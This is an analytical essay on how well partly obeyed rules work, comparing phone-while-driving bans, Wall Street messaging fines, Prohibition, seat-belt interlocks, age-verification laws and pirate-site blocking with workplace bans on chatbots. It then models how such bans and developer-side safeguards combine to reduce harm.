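In Washington, New York and Connecticut, drivers who broke the law had little chance of getting a ticket, and police ran no publicised campaigns against them. By 2008 Washington and New York had similar levels of enforcement, although tougher policing had at first seemed to explain why Washington drivers obeyed more. Connecticut had less enforcement than either but the largest lasting drop in the banned behaviour. Most of the drivers who stopped probably did so without much threat of punishment.

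Police can catch drivers who break hand-held phone bans. In 2010 and 2011, police in Hartford and Syracuse ran intensive enforcement campaigns, backed by television and radio advertisements. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, reports that they wrote 100 to 200 tickets per 10,000 residents in each of four waves, or 4,000 to 8,000 a year per 100,000 residents. Most police forces have other priorities, so these bans usually go unenforced.

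*Hand-held cell phone use while driving legislation and observed driver behavior* makes a wider comparison of states, using observations of more than 260,000 drivers across the United States. Among men, 2.4% were talking on a hand-held phone in states with a ban and 4.9% in states without one. Among women, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. The rate with a ban was therefore about 50% of the rate without one for men and 40% for women, so women gave up their phones more often, much as Norwegian women did when researchers asked students about a ban on ChatGPT. States with bans may already have had more cautious drivers, but the researchers adjusted for age, race, seat belt use and several other differences.

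Bans on texting while driving did worse. Between 2007 and January 2012, 33 states passed one, according to the economist's blog Conversable Economist (2013). Abouk and Adams (2013) had no count of drivers who texted, so in *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways* they studied fatal crashes involving a single vehicle with one occupant, the kind a distracted driver is most likely to cause. Bans that covered all drivers and let police stop a car for texting alone reduced these crashes moderately. Bans that police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else had at best no effect.

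Even the better bans worked for only a few months. UWM, where Adams taught, quotes him as saying drivers seem to react to the announcement of a ban and then return to their old habits.

Broader bans on phone use while driving seem to have had a lasting effect. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Bans on Cellphone Use While Driving and Traffic Fatalities*, analysed 616,289 deaths in passenger vehicle crashes from 1999 to 2016. In states that banned almost all hand-held use, the death rate among drivers was 7% lower than it would have been with no ban. The difference was about the same in a ban's first year as after two years or more. Bans on texting alone, or on calling alone, made no difference.

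Zhu and colleagues think this is largely because drivers can claim they were dialling a number, which is legal in some states, and an officer who sees them tapping on a phone can't tell whether they were texting. They cite a comparison of 14 states in which police wrote 2,022 tickets per 100,000 people a year where the law covered both calling and texting, and 14 per 100,000 where it covered only texting.

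The gain in safety is smaller than the drop in phone use. Zhu and colleagues found no reduction in deaths among passengers, pedestrians and other non-drivers, and the 2% drop in total deaths could be due to chance. Drivers may also have switched to hands-free calls, which are distracting too. This would be displacement, a shift from the restricted tool to one the rule doesn't cover. It may be only partial, since Zhu and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which a broad ban increased hands-free use but still reduced phone use overall. McCartt et al. reviewed 11 studies of crashes under phone bans and found widely varying results. They also found no good evidence that banning all phone use by teenage drivers reduced it.

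Arizona's ban on holding a phone while driving suggests that drivers obey such rules mainly when others can see them. The ban began in 2019, but police could give only warnings until 2021. *Evaluation of Arizona’s statewide handheld cellphone ban* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2026) compared the state with Nevada before and after tickets began, partly using data from insurers' safe-driving apps, which record how a phone moves. Time on hand-held calls fell by 26%, but scrolling and typing hardly changed, according to *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American car insurers. A phone held to the ear for a call is easier to see than one kept in the lap for reading messages.

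The 26% change shows what tickets added to an existing ban, because both periods came after the law had passed. The release wrongly describes it as a change from before the ban. If some drivers had put their phones down in 2019, the ban's full effect was larger.

### Bankers on WhatsApp

The closest parallel to unapproved chatbots at work is probably unapproved messaging on Wall Street. American law requires brokers and investment advisers to keep copies of most of their electronic business messages so that regulators can look for fraud. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, texting a client is legal in itself, but firms can't easily track some of the channels their staff use. Because the duty falls on the firm, an employee who discusses a deal on WhatsApp using a personal phone puts the employer in breach.

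Regulators had warned firms for years about staff sending messages outside approved channels, without much effect, according to Carlton Fields' *Regulators Hit Jackpot*. In September 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began investigating firms' record-keeping, and JPMorgan paid $200 million that December. The following September, ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported settlements in which 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion and 11 institutions paid another $710 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The firms admitted that they had not kept the substantial majority of these messages.

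Compliance Week puts the two agencies' penalties since December 2021 at nearly $3.6 billion. The SEC imposed more than $3 billion of that on over 100 firms, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*. The SEC's average penalty per firm fell from about $69 million in its 2022 wave to under $9 million in 2024 and about $5 million in January 2025, when Charles Schwab and Blackstone were among the firms that settled (Cavanaugh, 2025, *Charles Schwab & 11 other firms fined $63M by SEC*). The average may have fallen partly because the SEC began with the largest banks. Some firms also got lower penalties for cooperating.

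The fines show that regulators can enforce the rule, which many people in 2020 might have doubted. But a fine is evidence only that regulators found past messages, so it can't be used to estimate how many bankers still text their clients. There seems to be no public count of staff messaging before and after the fines, so no one can calculate how much of it continues.

Enforcement was possible because every message has a recipient, who keeps a copy even if the sender deletes theirs, and because the regulator fines the firm, which then has its own reason to watch thousands of employees. The SEC and CFTC also made firms hire independent consultants to review how they deal with staff who break the rules. A hospital that bans ChatGPT has only some of these advantages. Only the developer receives the doctor's question, and in most places no one fines the hospital when staff ignore its policy.

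### Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them.

Illegal sellers kept no public accounts during Prohibition, so economists have to estimate how much people drank by looking at the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to 60–70%.

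Those percentages compare drinking with the years before the ban, so they measure the share that survived it only if drinking would otherwise have stayed constant. Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank almost the same amount just after repeal as in Prohibition's last years, and that drinking returned to roughly its old level only later. The law may have made hardly any difference by the end, or it may have changed habits that took years to change back. The Depression also complicates the comparison, since many people had little money for drink in 1933.

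Later estimates of Prohibition's effects vary. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared states and found that national Prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One of Miron's explanations is that black-market sellers avoided taxes and regulation, so prices may not have risen much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that calls Prohibition a failure, cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that people bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. It adds that drinking had been declining since 1910.

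So the remaining share of drinking by the late 1920s was somewhere between 0.6 and 1. Even at 0.6, most drinking continued, and at 0.8 the law would still have prevented a good deal of harm. Prohibition's reputation as a rule that nobody obeyed rests on how visible the violations were. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes people breaking it "massively and openly", with speakeasies, smugglers and bathtub gin. People who gave up drinking because it had become expensive or embarrassing don't appear in these stories.

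### The car that would not start

In August 1973, NHTSA began requiring an ignition interlock in new cars. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then fastened the seat belt or pulled it more than four inches from its resting position. Drivers had defeated an earlier buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat, and the interlock was meant to stop both tricks.

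The seat-belt interlock rule worked at first. *Buckling Up* summarises two studies that counted belted drivers in traffic. One, covering 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and light. NHTSA's study of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. Driving without a belt, which the rule was meant to prevent, was therefore about half as common in the interlock cars.

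Many owners then disconnected the interlock or found a way round it. A later NHTSA survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found belts in use in 29.2% of 1974 cars and 21.1% of 1976 cars, which had only the short reminder. The rate of unbelted driving in the 1974 cars was therefore still about 0.9 times the rate in the 1976 cars. Carmakers had obeyed the rule, but it didn't apply to car owners, who could disable the wiring themselves.

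Before requiring the seat belt interlock, the government appears to have funded only one study comparing the systems, in rental cars. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock and roughly 50% in cars with only a buzzer, so the study gave no strong reason to expect the interlock to work better than the buzzer.

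In 1974 Congress took away NHTSA's power to require interlocks or continuous buzzers. According to the National Academies, that restriction still applied three decades later.

Laws on seat belt use eventually worked. States began making it an offence to drive unbelted in the 1980s, after carmakers had lobbied heavily for such laws, and by 1992 the laws covered 93% of Americans. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% in the others. Police can easily see through a windscreen whether a driver is wearing a belt. *Buckling Up* also reports that belt use averaged 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totalled at least $30, though those states may also have policed their roads more strictly.

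Public opinion on seat belts also changed. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred by two to one automatic protection, such as air bags, to laws or devices that forced them to buckle up. About a quarter said they usually wore a belt, and by the early 2000s 75% did.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other American states have passed laws requiring websites with a lot of adult content to check that visitors are over 18, for example with a government ID. The websites can be anywhere in the world, and while some comply, others ignore the law.

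*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, used Google's records of how often people in each state search for a term. It compared each state that had an age-verification law with a combination of states that had none, weighted to match that state's past searches. The estimated effect is the difference in searches between the state and the combination after the law.

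The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports results three months after the age verification laws took effect. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. The results stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the analysis using many other reasonable methods.

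They conclude that the laws probably reduced total consumption, but the size of the reduction depends on how popular the two sites were beforehand. If both had attracted the same number of searches, the total would have fallen by about 1%. If the complying site had been twice as popular as the other, it would have fallen by 18%. The reduction would be smaller if some users moved to smaller sites.

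Searches are also an imperfect measure of what people watch. Lang and colleagues checked them against traffic data and found that searches and visits rose and fell together. But someone who installs a VPN may appear to Google to be in another state, so the 51% could include people who still visit the complying site. A person who searches for "VPN" may only have read about the law in the news. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticises a separate analysis of Google searches, by the economist George Ford, on similar grounds. That analysis, published by the Phoenix Center, found that extra searches for VPNs lasted about 20 weeks, while extra searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading.

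None of these data distinguish children from adults, so they can't show whether the laws achieved their purpose. If a 14-year-old gave up at an age check and an adult moved to another site, the law worked as intended for the 14-year-old. The worry is that teenagers also move to sites that put less effort into removing illegal material.

### Blocking pirate sites in Britain

British courts took a third approach to film piracy. They ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block piracy sites, because most of the sites were out of reach and the courts didn't pursue viewers. The films stayed online, and anyone with a VPN could still access them.

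In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of blocking, using records from a company that pays people to let it log the websites they visit. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely used them, because any change in behaviour caused by a block should be largest among the heavy users.

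| Date | Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPN sites | Legal paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay | More visits | More visits | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites, no fall at torrent sites | More visits | Up about 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fewer visits | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

The streaming figures apply to people who had used the blocked sites, about a quarter of the 2014 sample.

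After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, visits to it by the group that had used it most fell from 231 a month to 12. Their visits to other torrent sites, which list files that users download from one another, rose from 80 to 103, replacing about a tenth of the lost visits. These raw figures suggest that the block had some effect, although people often cite the 2012 result as proof that blocking one site is useless. Visits are a poor guide to how many films people copied, though, since one visit can lead to many downloads. The heaviest users in any three-month period also tend to cut back in the next, so some of the drop may have happened without the block.

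Blocking many sites could work better because it makes people fear the law, or because it makes piracy more of a nuisance, since people have to find and learn to use an unfamiliar site that may carry malicious software. Danaher and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the 2013 results support it. Fear of the law should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but visits fell only at the file-hosting sites, which had become harder to search because the blocked sites included directories of links to them.

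The increase in legal viewing was small, between 0.16 and 0.25 extra visits to a streaming site per affected person each month. The researchers followed users for only three months after each block, so they could not tell whether people eventually found new pirate sites. Their research group receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, but Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds. A follow-up by the same group found similar effects elsewhere. Content Cafe (2024), an industry site, gives the increases in legal viewing as 8.1% and 3.1% after two waves of blocking in India and 5.2% after one in Brazil.

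### What separated the rules that held

Most of the differences seem to come from what substitutes people had, whether others could see a violation, how many people or firms the authorities had to police, and how much the public supported the rule. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but there are too few cases to test it.

| Restriction | Easiest substitute | Visible violation? | Whom the authorities policed | Did it hold? |
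|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held calls while driving | Hands-free calls, mostly legal | Yes | Millions of drivers | Largely |
| Texting while driving | Texting with the phone out of sight | Barely | Millions of drivers | For a few months |
| Unrecorded messages on Wall Street | The firm's own recorded system | Later, from the other person's phone | Firms | Unknown |
| Alcohol sales | Bootleg alcohol | Often | Countless small sellers | Partly, then less |
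| Driving unbelted, via the interlock | Disconnecting it | Only by inspecting the car | A few carmakers | Until owners disconnected it |
| Pornography without age checks | Sites that ignore the law | Yes, to anyone who visits the site | Websites worldwide | On complying sites |
| Pirate sites | Other pirate sites, or legal streaming | Yes, to internet providers | Six internet providers | When courts blocked many sites |

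Close substitutes can help a rule succeed when they are legal and undermine it when they are not. Drivers who wanted to talk on the phone could buy a headset, and film fans could subscribe to Netflix, which had opened in Britain in January 2012, a few months before the first block. Both groups could get most of what they wanted without breaking the rules. But for visitors to a pornography site that asked for identity documents, the easiest alternative was often a site that ignored the law.

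The easiest alternative to a restricted chatbot is usually one the rule doesn't cover. If a hospital blocks only ChatGPT, a doctor can open a rival chatbot in seconds, much as film pirates could turn to other sites when British courts blocked a single one in 2012. Italy's block had the same gap, since it left GitHub Copilot working. An office network can block dozens of AI services at once, but this won't have the effect that blocking 53 pirate sites had if staff can use their own phones. Staff also don't face the nuisance that put off film pirates, because the leading chatbots are well known and easy to use. An approved chatbot could replace the blocked ones, as Netflix did for some film pirates, if it's about as good as the ones people already know. Substitutes are harder to reach when they depend on another person. Austin's detectives, for example, had to ask a neighbouring force to run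 their facial recognition searches.

Chatbot use on a phone is hard to see, which makes it much more like a driver texting in their lap than one holding a phone to their ear. Employers can detect some use by monitoring company computers, and ICML detected some with a hidden mark in the papers it sent out. But most of what Arizona drivers did with their phones below the window continued after ticketing began, and the same is probably true of chatbot use on private phones.

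Many institutions allow AI for some tasks and forbid it for others, as ICML's permissive policy did. Someone who drafts with a chatbot can then say they only fixed the grammar, just as a driver who was texting can say they were dialling. A ban on all AI use would remove this excuse, but it would also forbid the uses that people value most and that do the least harm, so more people would probably resent and break it.

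Restrictions are easier to enforce when there are fewer organizations to watch. Courts could supervise six internet providers, and the SEC could investigate about a hundred financial firms, but no agency could watch every still and bar in the United States during Prohibition. Chatbot users are as numerous as drinkers, but most work for someone a regulator could hold responsible. Some managers now tolerate unapproved use. Fining hospitals or law firms when staff break AI rules would give managers the incentive banks now have to enforce the rules. Evidence would be harder to get than on Wall Street, though, because chatbot conversations are often stored in private accounts that employers can't open.

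Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make restrictions on AI tools even harder to enforce. A person who runs one on a home computer leaves no record with any company, and is about as hard to find as someone who made gin at home during Prohibition. So far, running one takes more effort than opening ChatGPT, which probably limits the practice to enthusiasts, such as the Swedish doctors who built their own tools.

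The seat-belt interlock cut unbelted driving by half but was repealed after about a year, because it annoyed nearly every driver who bought a new car, including those who only wanted to move it a few yards. NHTSA might have learned how much people would dislike it from a proper trial. Institutions that write AI rules can run such trials cheaply, and ICML went some way towards this by asking its reviewers which policy they preferred.

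An employer can ban a tool without a majority vote of its staff, but it needs managers to back the ban, and the people with the most to lose are often those who do the best work with the tool. Seat belt laws give some reason for patience, since most Americans opposed them in 1978 and they became normal within a generation. But an employee who gives up a chatbot may fall behind colleagues who keep using it, a disadvantage at work that drivers didn't face when they started wearing seat belts.

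Early results tend to overstate a rule's lasting effect. Distracted driving in Colorado fell by 8.3% in the first month after a hands-free law took effect and by 4.7% over the year, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Colorado’s hands-free law linked to 4.7% drop in distracted driving* (2026). Danaher and colleagues report that after Sweden made it easier to sue people who shared music illegally, music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened. Connecticut and Washington, D.C. are the exceptions among the cases here, because most of the initial drop in phone use there lasted for years.

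Researchers measured the effects of several AI rules within weeks or months of their introduction. ICML's experiment covered one round of reviewing, and the dip among the cancer journals' reviewers lasted only one quarter.

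## How much protection a partly followed rule gives

A ban that halves chatbot use does not necessarily halve the harm, because the use that continues may be more or less risky than the use that stopped. As a fraction of the harm there would have been without the rule, what remains is

harm left = f × h

Here f is the share of uses that remain under the rule, and h is the average harm of a remaining use divided by the average harm of a use without the rule. If fh is 1, the rule has not changed total harm, and if fh is above 1, the rule has increased it.

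Suppose an employer's ban cuts AI use to a third, as Danish bans may have done, and each remaining use is 50% more harmful than before. Then f is 1/3, h is 1.5, and half the harm remains. Crowd workers whom researchers asked not to use AI still used it 87% as much, so f was 0.87. If h were 1.2 for them, the request would have slightly increased the harm, to 104%. The values of f come from measurements, but these values of h are only illustrations.

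The last column of the table shows 1/f, which is how large h would have to be for each rule to backfire.

| Rule | f | Harm left if h = 0.8 | Harm left if h = 1.2 | Harm left if h = 1.5 | Rule backfires if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish employer bans, low estimate | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Danish employer bans, high estimate | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| ICML's ban on reviewers | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
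| Request to crowd workers | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.15 |

Strictly, f should count uses, but the Danish surveys counted people. If a third of the users continue but each uses a chatbot half as often as before, only a sixth of the use remains.

The formula also assumes that the tool does net harm. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the essential keywords, while those it judged human-written kept 31%. If missing information were the only concern, workers who obeyed the request would have made the summaries worse. But the researchers wanted to study how people write.

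### What changes the harm of each use

Confidential data is at more risk in a personal account. The law firm Fenwick's *Federal Court Rules Communications with an AI Model About Legal Strategy* notes that services sold to companies are more likely than consumer products to come with confidentiality terms. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, add that consumer chatbots generally lack the contract that American health privacy law requires of firms handling patient data. A nurse who types the same question into a private account instead of the hospital's can therefore do more damage.

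In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect 31 documents that a defendant had made with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. The defendant broke no workplace rule, but an employee who discussed the company's legal troubles on a private account might lose the same protection. Using a business account may not prevent this, because the reasoning also extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026).

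People who hide their AI use also have nobody to ask about it. Bello and Hastings describe an employee of a community bank who used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2026. A colleague might have stopped the upload if the employee had mentioned it first.

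Permitted use can leak data too, however. Samsung allowed staff to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about twenty days three engineers had entered source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting. Samsung then banned it. The leaks happened while ChatGPT was allowed, so they are part of the harm that a ban is meant to reduce, although people sometimes cite them to show the dangers of shadow AI.

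A ban can also raise h by changing who still uses AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much to hand over to AI and how hard to check the results. In the model, tiny differences in the ability to check lead to sharply different behaviour, so one worker does better with AI while another relies on it too much and checks too little. If real workers behave like this, a few of them cause most of the harm, and those few may ignore a ban.

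A rule cannot increase total harm just by changing who still uses a tool. Suppose eight careful employees each cause one unit of harm a year and two careless ones each cause six, for a total of 20. A ban stops the eight careful employees but not the two careless ones. The average remaining user is now three times as harmful as the average user was before (h = 3), but only a fifth of the users remain (f = 0.2), so harm falls to 12 units, 60% of the original total. Total harm rises only if some people behave worse than they would have without the ban, for example by moving to a riskier account or not asking for help.

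Some people may take more care instead. The Swedish doctor left out the patient's name as a precaution, and someone who fears discovery may check an AI answer more carefully before passing it off as their own. An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) hints at this. Workers on a categorisation task who knew that a human resources specialist could see whether they relied on AI followed its recommendations 14% less often than workers without this observer. They also took about 10% longer, which may mean that they tried harder, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. Extra effort need not mean better answers, since the paper's model predicts that people who turn down useful advice will be less accurate.

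The experiment was about visible use, so it supports logging and disclosure more than bans. When nobody can enforce a ban, workers have less reason to expect anyone to see them using AI.

Many people also hide their AI use where there is no ban. Canale and Soulis cite the Melbourne study, in which 61% of employees avoided revealing when they had used AI, although only 6% reported a ban on it. If most use is already hidden, a ban can't increase hiding much, which would keep h closer to 1.

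### What data breaches suggest

The nearest thing to a measurement of h comes from IBM, which sells security and AI governance software. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. A fifth of the organisations said they had had a security incident involving shadow AI. Those breaches cost an average of $4.63 million, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches.

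Shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, at an average cost of $5.39 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average for all breaches at $4.99 million.

Both averages include the shadow AI breaches, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The figures in the table exclude them, on the assumption that the share of incidents equals the share of breaches.

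| Comparison | Costlier group | Cheaper group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow AI breaches and all others, 2025 | $4.63m | $4.39m | 1.05 |
| Shadow AI breaches and attacks on the organisation's own AI, 2025 | $4.63m | $4.46m | 1.04 |
| Organisations with much shadow AI and those with little or none, 2025 | $4.74m | $4.07m | 1.16 |
| Shadow AI breaches and all others, 2026 | $5.39m | $4.69m | 1.15 |

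If h were 1.15, a Danish-style ban with f of one third would leave 38% of the harm, and the request to crowd workers would leave the harm almost unchanged.

These ratios are weak evidence about h. They compare the cost per breach, whereas h compares the harm per use, and most uses never cause a breach. If use on a private account were twice as likely to end in a breach, h would be more than 2 even though the breaches cost only slightly more. The sample also leaves out every organisation whose staff used unapproved tools without incident. IBM says its sampling was not scientific and that nobody can calculate margins of error from it.

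Most of the shadow AI in the sample may not have broken any rule, since 63% of the organisations in the 2025 study had no AI governance policy. Organisations with many departments and old systems could also have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches, without one causing the other.

IBM attributes the extra cost to slower discovery, as one would expect with hidden use. But breaches involving shadow AI took 247 days to find and contain, only six days longer than the 241 for all breaches. The organisations' own security teams also found 57% of the shadow AI incidents, compared with 50% of all breaches, so these incidents were not especially well hidden. Concealment could still be expensive when it causes a long delay. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost 29% more than shorter ones, though some of the longer ones were probably harder to deal with from the start.

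Some authors argue that bans do nothing or backfire, but they offer few measurements. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe arguments in recent literature that restrictive rules can encourage informal AI use and make the risks worse. In Bello and Hastings's numerical model, prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline because the central measure of risk falls only as an organisation installs more of seven kinds of security software, such as tools that stop confidential files from leaving the network. A ban includes none of these, so by definition it scores the same as the baseline on that measure. In effect, Bello and Hastings assume that f × h is about 1.

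They say clearly that the model is not empirical, but Canale and Soulis cite it to support their claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

### Harms that add up and harms where one event is enough

The formula so far assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for wrong notes in patient records or for customers' details that staff paste into chatbots. If a hospital prevents half of the wrong notes, roughly half as many patients suffer from them, and one more wrong note doesn't cancel the benefit.

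Other harms come almost entirely from the first event. Once a company's secret formula is public, a second leak hardly matters, and if one person uses AI to help cause a deadly outbreak, it is little comfort that others didn't. For harms like these, what matters is the chance of at least one event. With N users who each have a chance p of causing it in a year,

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(fN)

If the rule changes how people use the tool, the chance per user changes from p to h × p. The table is based on 1,000 users and a rule that cuts use by two thirds without changing that chance.

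| Chance per user (p) | Events expected without the rule (N × p) | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3.3% |

A frequent objection to rules on use, that one violator is enough to cause an incident, holds only if incidents would be common without the rule. In the first row, the rule removes two thirds of the use but hardly any of the risk, and it would have to stop about 99 of every 100 uses to bring the risk down to 10%. In the last row, the rule removes about two thirds of the risk, just as it would for wrong notes.

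Even in the first row, the rule delays the first event. At ten events a year, the first comes after about five weeks on average without the rule and about sixteen with it. That could matter if a developer is about to fix the fault, or if the secret will be public by the summer anyway.

For the most serious harms, N × p may be small. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of Swiss life scientists, most of whom rated the risk of deliberate misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years and that the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only large-scale case to have come out of research. These views predate chatbots, which may have raised p by helping people who lack the skills.

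### People who mean to do harm

The 3.3% figure doesn't apply to bioterrorism, because the formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to obey. An employer's AI policy won't deter someone planning a serious crime, so f for such a person is probably close to 1, whatever it is for their colleagues.

Suppose an organisation has 990 well-meaning users and 10 who intend harm. Each well-meaning user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster by accident in a year, and each malicious user has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one on purpose. A ban cuts use among the first group to a third and has no effect on the second. Total use falls by 66%, but the expected number of disasters a year falls only from about 0.110 to 0.103, so 94% of the expected harm remains.

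If accidents were the main problem, and each well-meaning user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the same ban would leave only 39% of the harm. Most violations of AI rules at work probably fit this case better. Canale and Soulis describe the typical user of an unapproved tool as well-intentioned, often unaware of any policy and not trying to hide. They also concede that a determined user with administrator rights on a computer can defeat a detector running on it.

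Malicious insiders still deserve some weight, because the breaches they cause tend to be more expensive. In IBM's 2025 data, these breaches cost an average of $4.92 million, 36% more than those caused by insiders' mistakes.

A ban can help indirectly against malicious users by making them easier to find. In this example, 10 of the 1,000 people using chatbots before the ban meant harm, so an investigator who picked a user at random had a 1% chance of finding one of them. After the ban, 340 people still use chatbots, including all 10 who mean harm, so the chance is about 3%. This helps only if the investigator can see the use, and malicious users have the most reason to move it where the investigator can't see it.

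### Adding a safeguard on the developer's side

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or block accounts that make them. The protection this gives can be written in similar terms:

harm prevented = c × s × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of use that the safeguard covers, s is the share of harmful use it stops there, and d is displacement, the share of the people it stops who then get the same help elsewhere. If a safeguard covers 90% of use and stops 80% of the harmful use there, and a quarter of the people it stops go elsewhere, it prevents 54% of the harm and leaves 46%. All the numbers in this part are illustrative.

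Strictly, c should be the share of harmful use, not of all use, that happens on products with safeguards. If people who intend harm avoid those products, c might be only 0.5, and the safeguard would prevent 30% of the harm.

The value of s depends heavily on the kind of harm. A request for help making a pathogen is suspicious in itself. But the Samsung engineers' source code would have looked much like any other programmer's, and a chatbot cannot check which tools a hospital has approved. Refusals therefore do little to prevent leaks by honest staff.

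Suppose an organisation has a ban that leaves half the harm and a safeguard that leaves 46%. If they work independently, 23% remains. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the independence condition matters. They discuss methods of making AI systems themselves safe, but the same arithmetic applies. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

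Dung and Mai use the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes in a ban and a safeguard may line up because the same determined people get through both. The table shows a hypothetical case in which careless and determined users each cause half of the harm.

| | Harm left from careless users | Harm left from determined users | Total harm left |
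|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Safeguard that mostly stops careless users | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Ban with that safeguard | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Safeguard that only stops determined users | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Ban with that safeguard | 33% | 30% | 32% |

If the layers were independent, the ban would leave 40% of the harm when combined with the first safeguard and 43% with the second. In fact the first combination leaves 50%, because both layers miss the determined users, and the second leaves only 32%, because each layer catches what the other misses. The second safeguard is slightly weaker on its own but works much better with the ban.

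Dung and Mai similarly conclude that, in research, a method that fails in different circumstances from the others is often more useful than a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. In Bello and Hastings's workplace example, software that blocks uploads of confidential files can't catch invented court cases, because nothing confidential leaves the firm, so someone has to check the filing.

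A rule on use can also weaken a developer's safeguard by driving people away from the products that have it. Canale and Soulis warn that blocking tools without being able to see what people use only pushes people into less visible channels. Some people may turn to an open-weight model on their own computer.

Suppose a ban leads half of the remaining users of protected products to switch to unprotected ones, so that c falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The safeguard now leaves 73% of the harm instead of 46%. If the ban has cut use to a third of its previous level, the ban and safeguard together leave only 24%, which is better than either alone. If the ban has cut use only to 87%, they leave 64%, and the organisation would have been better off with the safeguard alone.

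An approved-tool list can have the opposite effect. If a hospital licenses a chatbot with good safeguards and staff switch to it from unprotected tools, c goes up, even if nobody uses AI any less.

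## Whether the failures are a case for regulating developers

If people go on using chatbots after an employer or a journal has told them to stop, it may seem simpler to regulate the few companies that make the chatbots. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Rules on use leave much of the restricted use in place.
2. The use that remains causes much of the harm the rules are meant to prevent.
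3. A rule on developers reaches use that sector rules miss.
4. Developers can prevent the harm without knowing who is using the tool, or in what setting.
5. The cost to harmless use is acceptable.

The conclusion is that governments should put the main safety duties on developers. The first two premises don't support it on their own, because someone who accepts them might decide that hospitals should enforce their rules more strictly. The other three would be a reason to regulate developers even if every doctor used only the AI tools on the hospital's list. So the poor record of some rules on use matters less to this argument than it seems to.

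### How much use the rules leave

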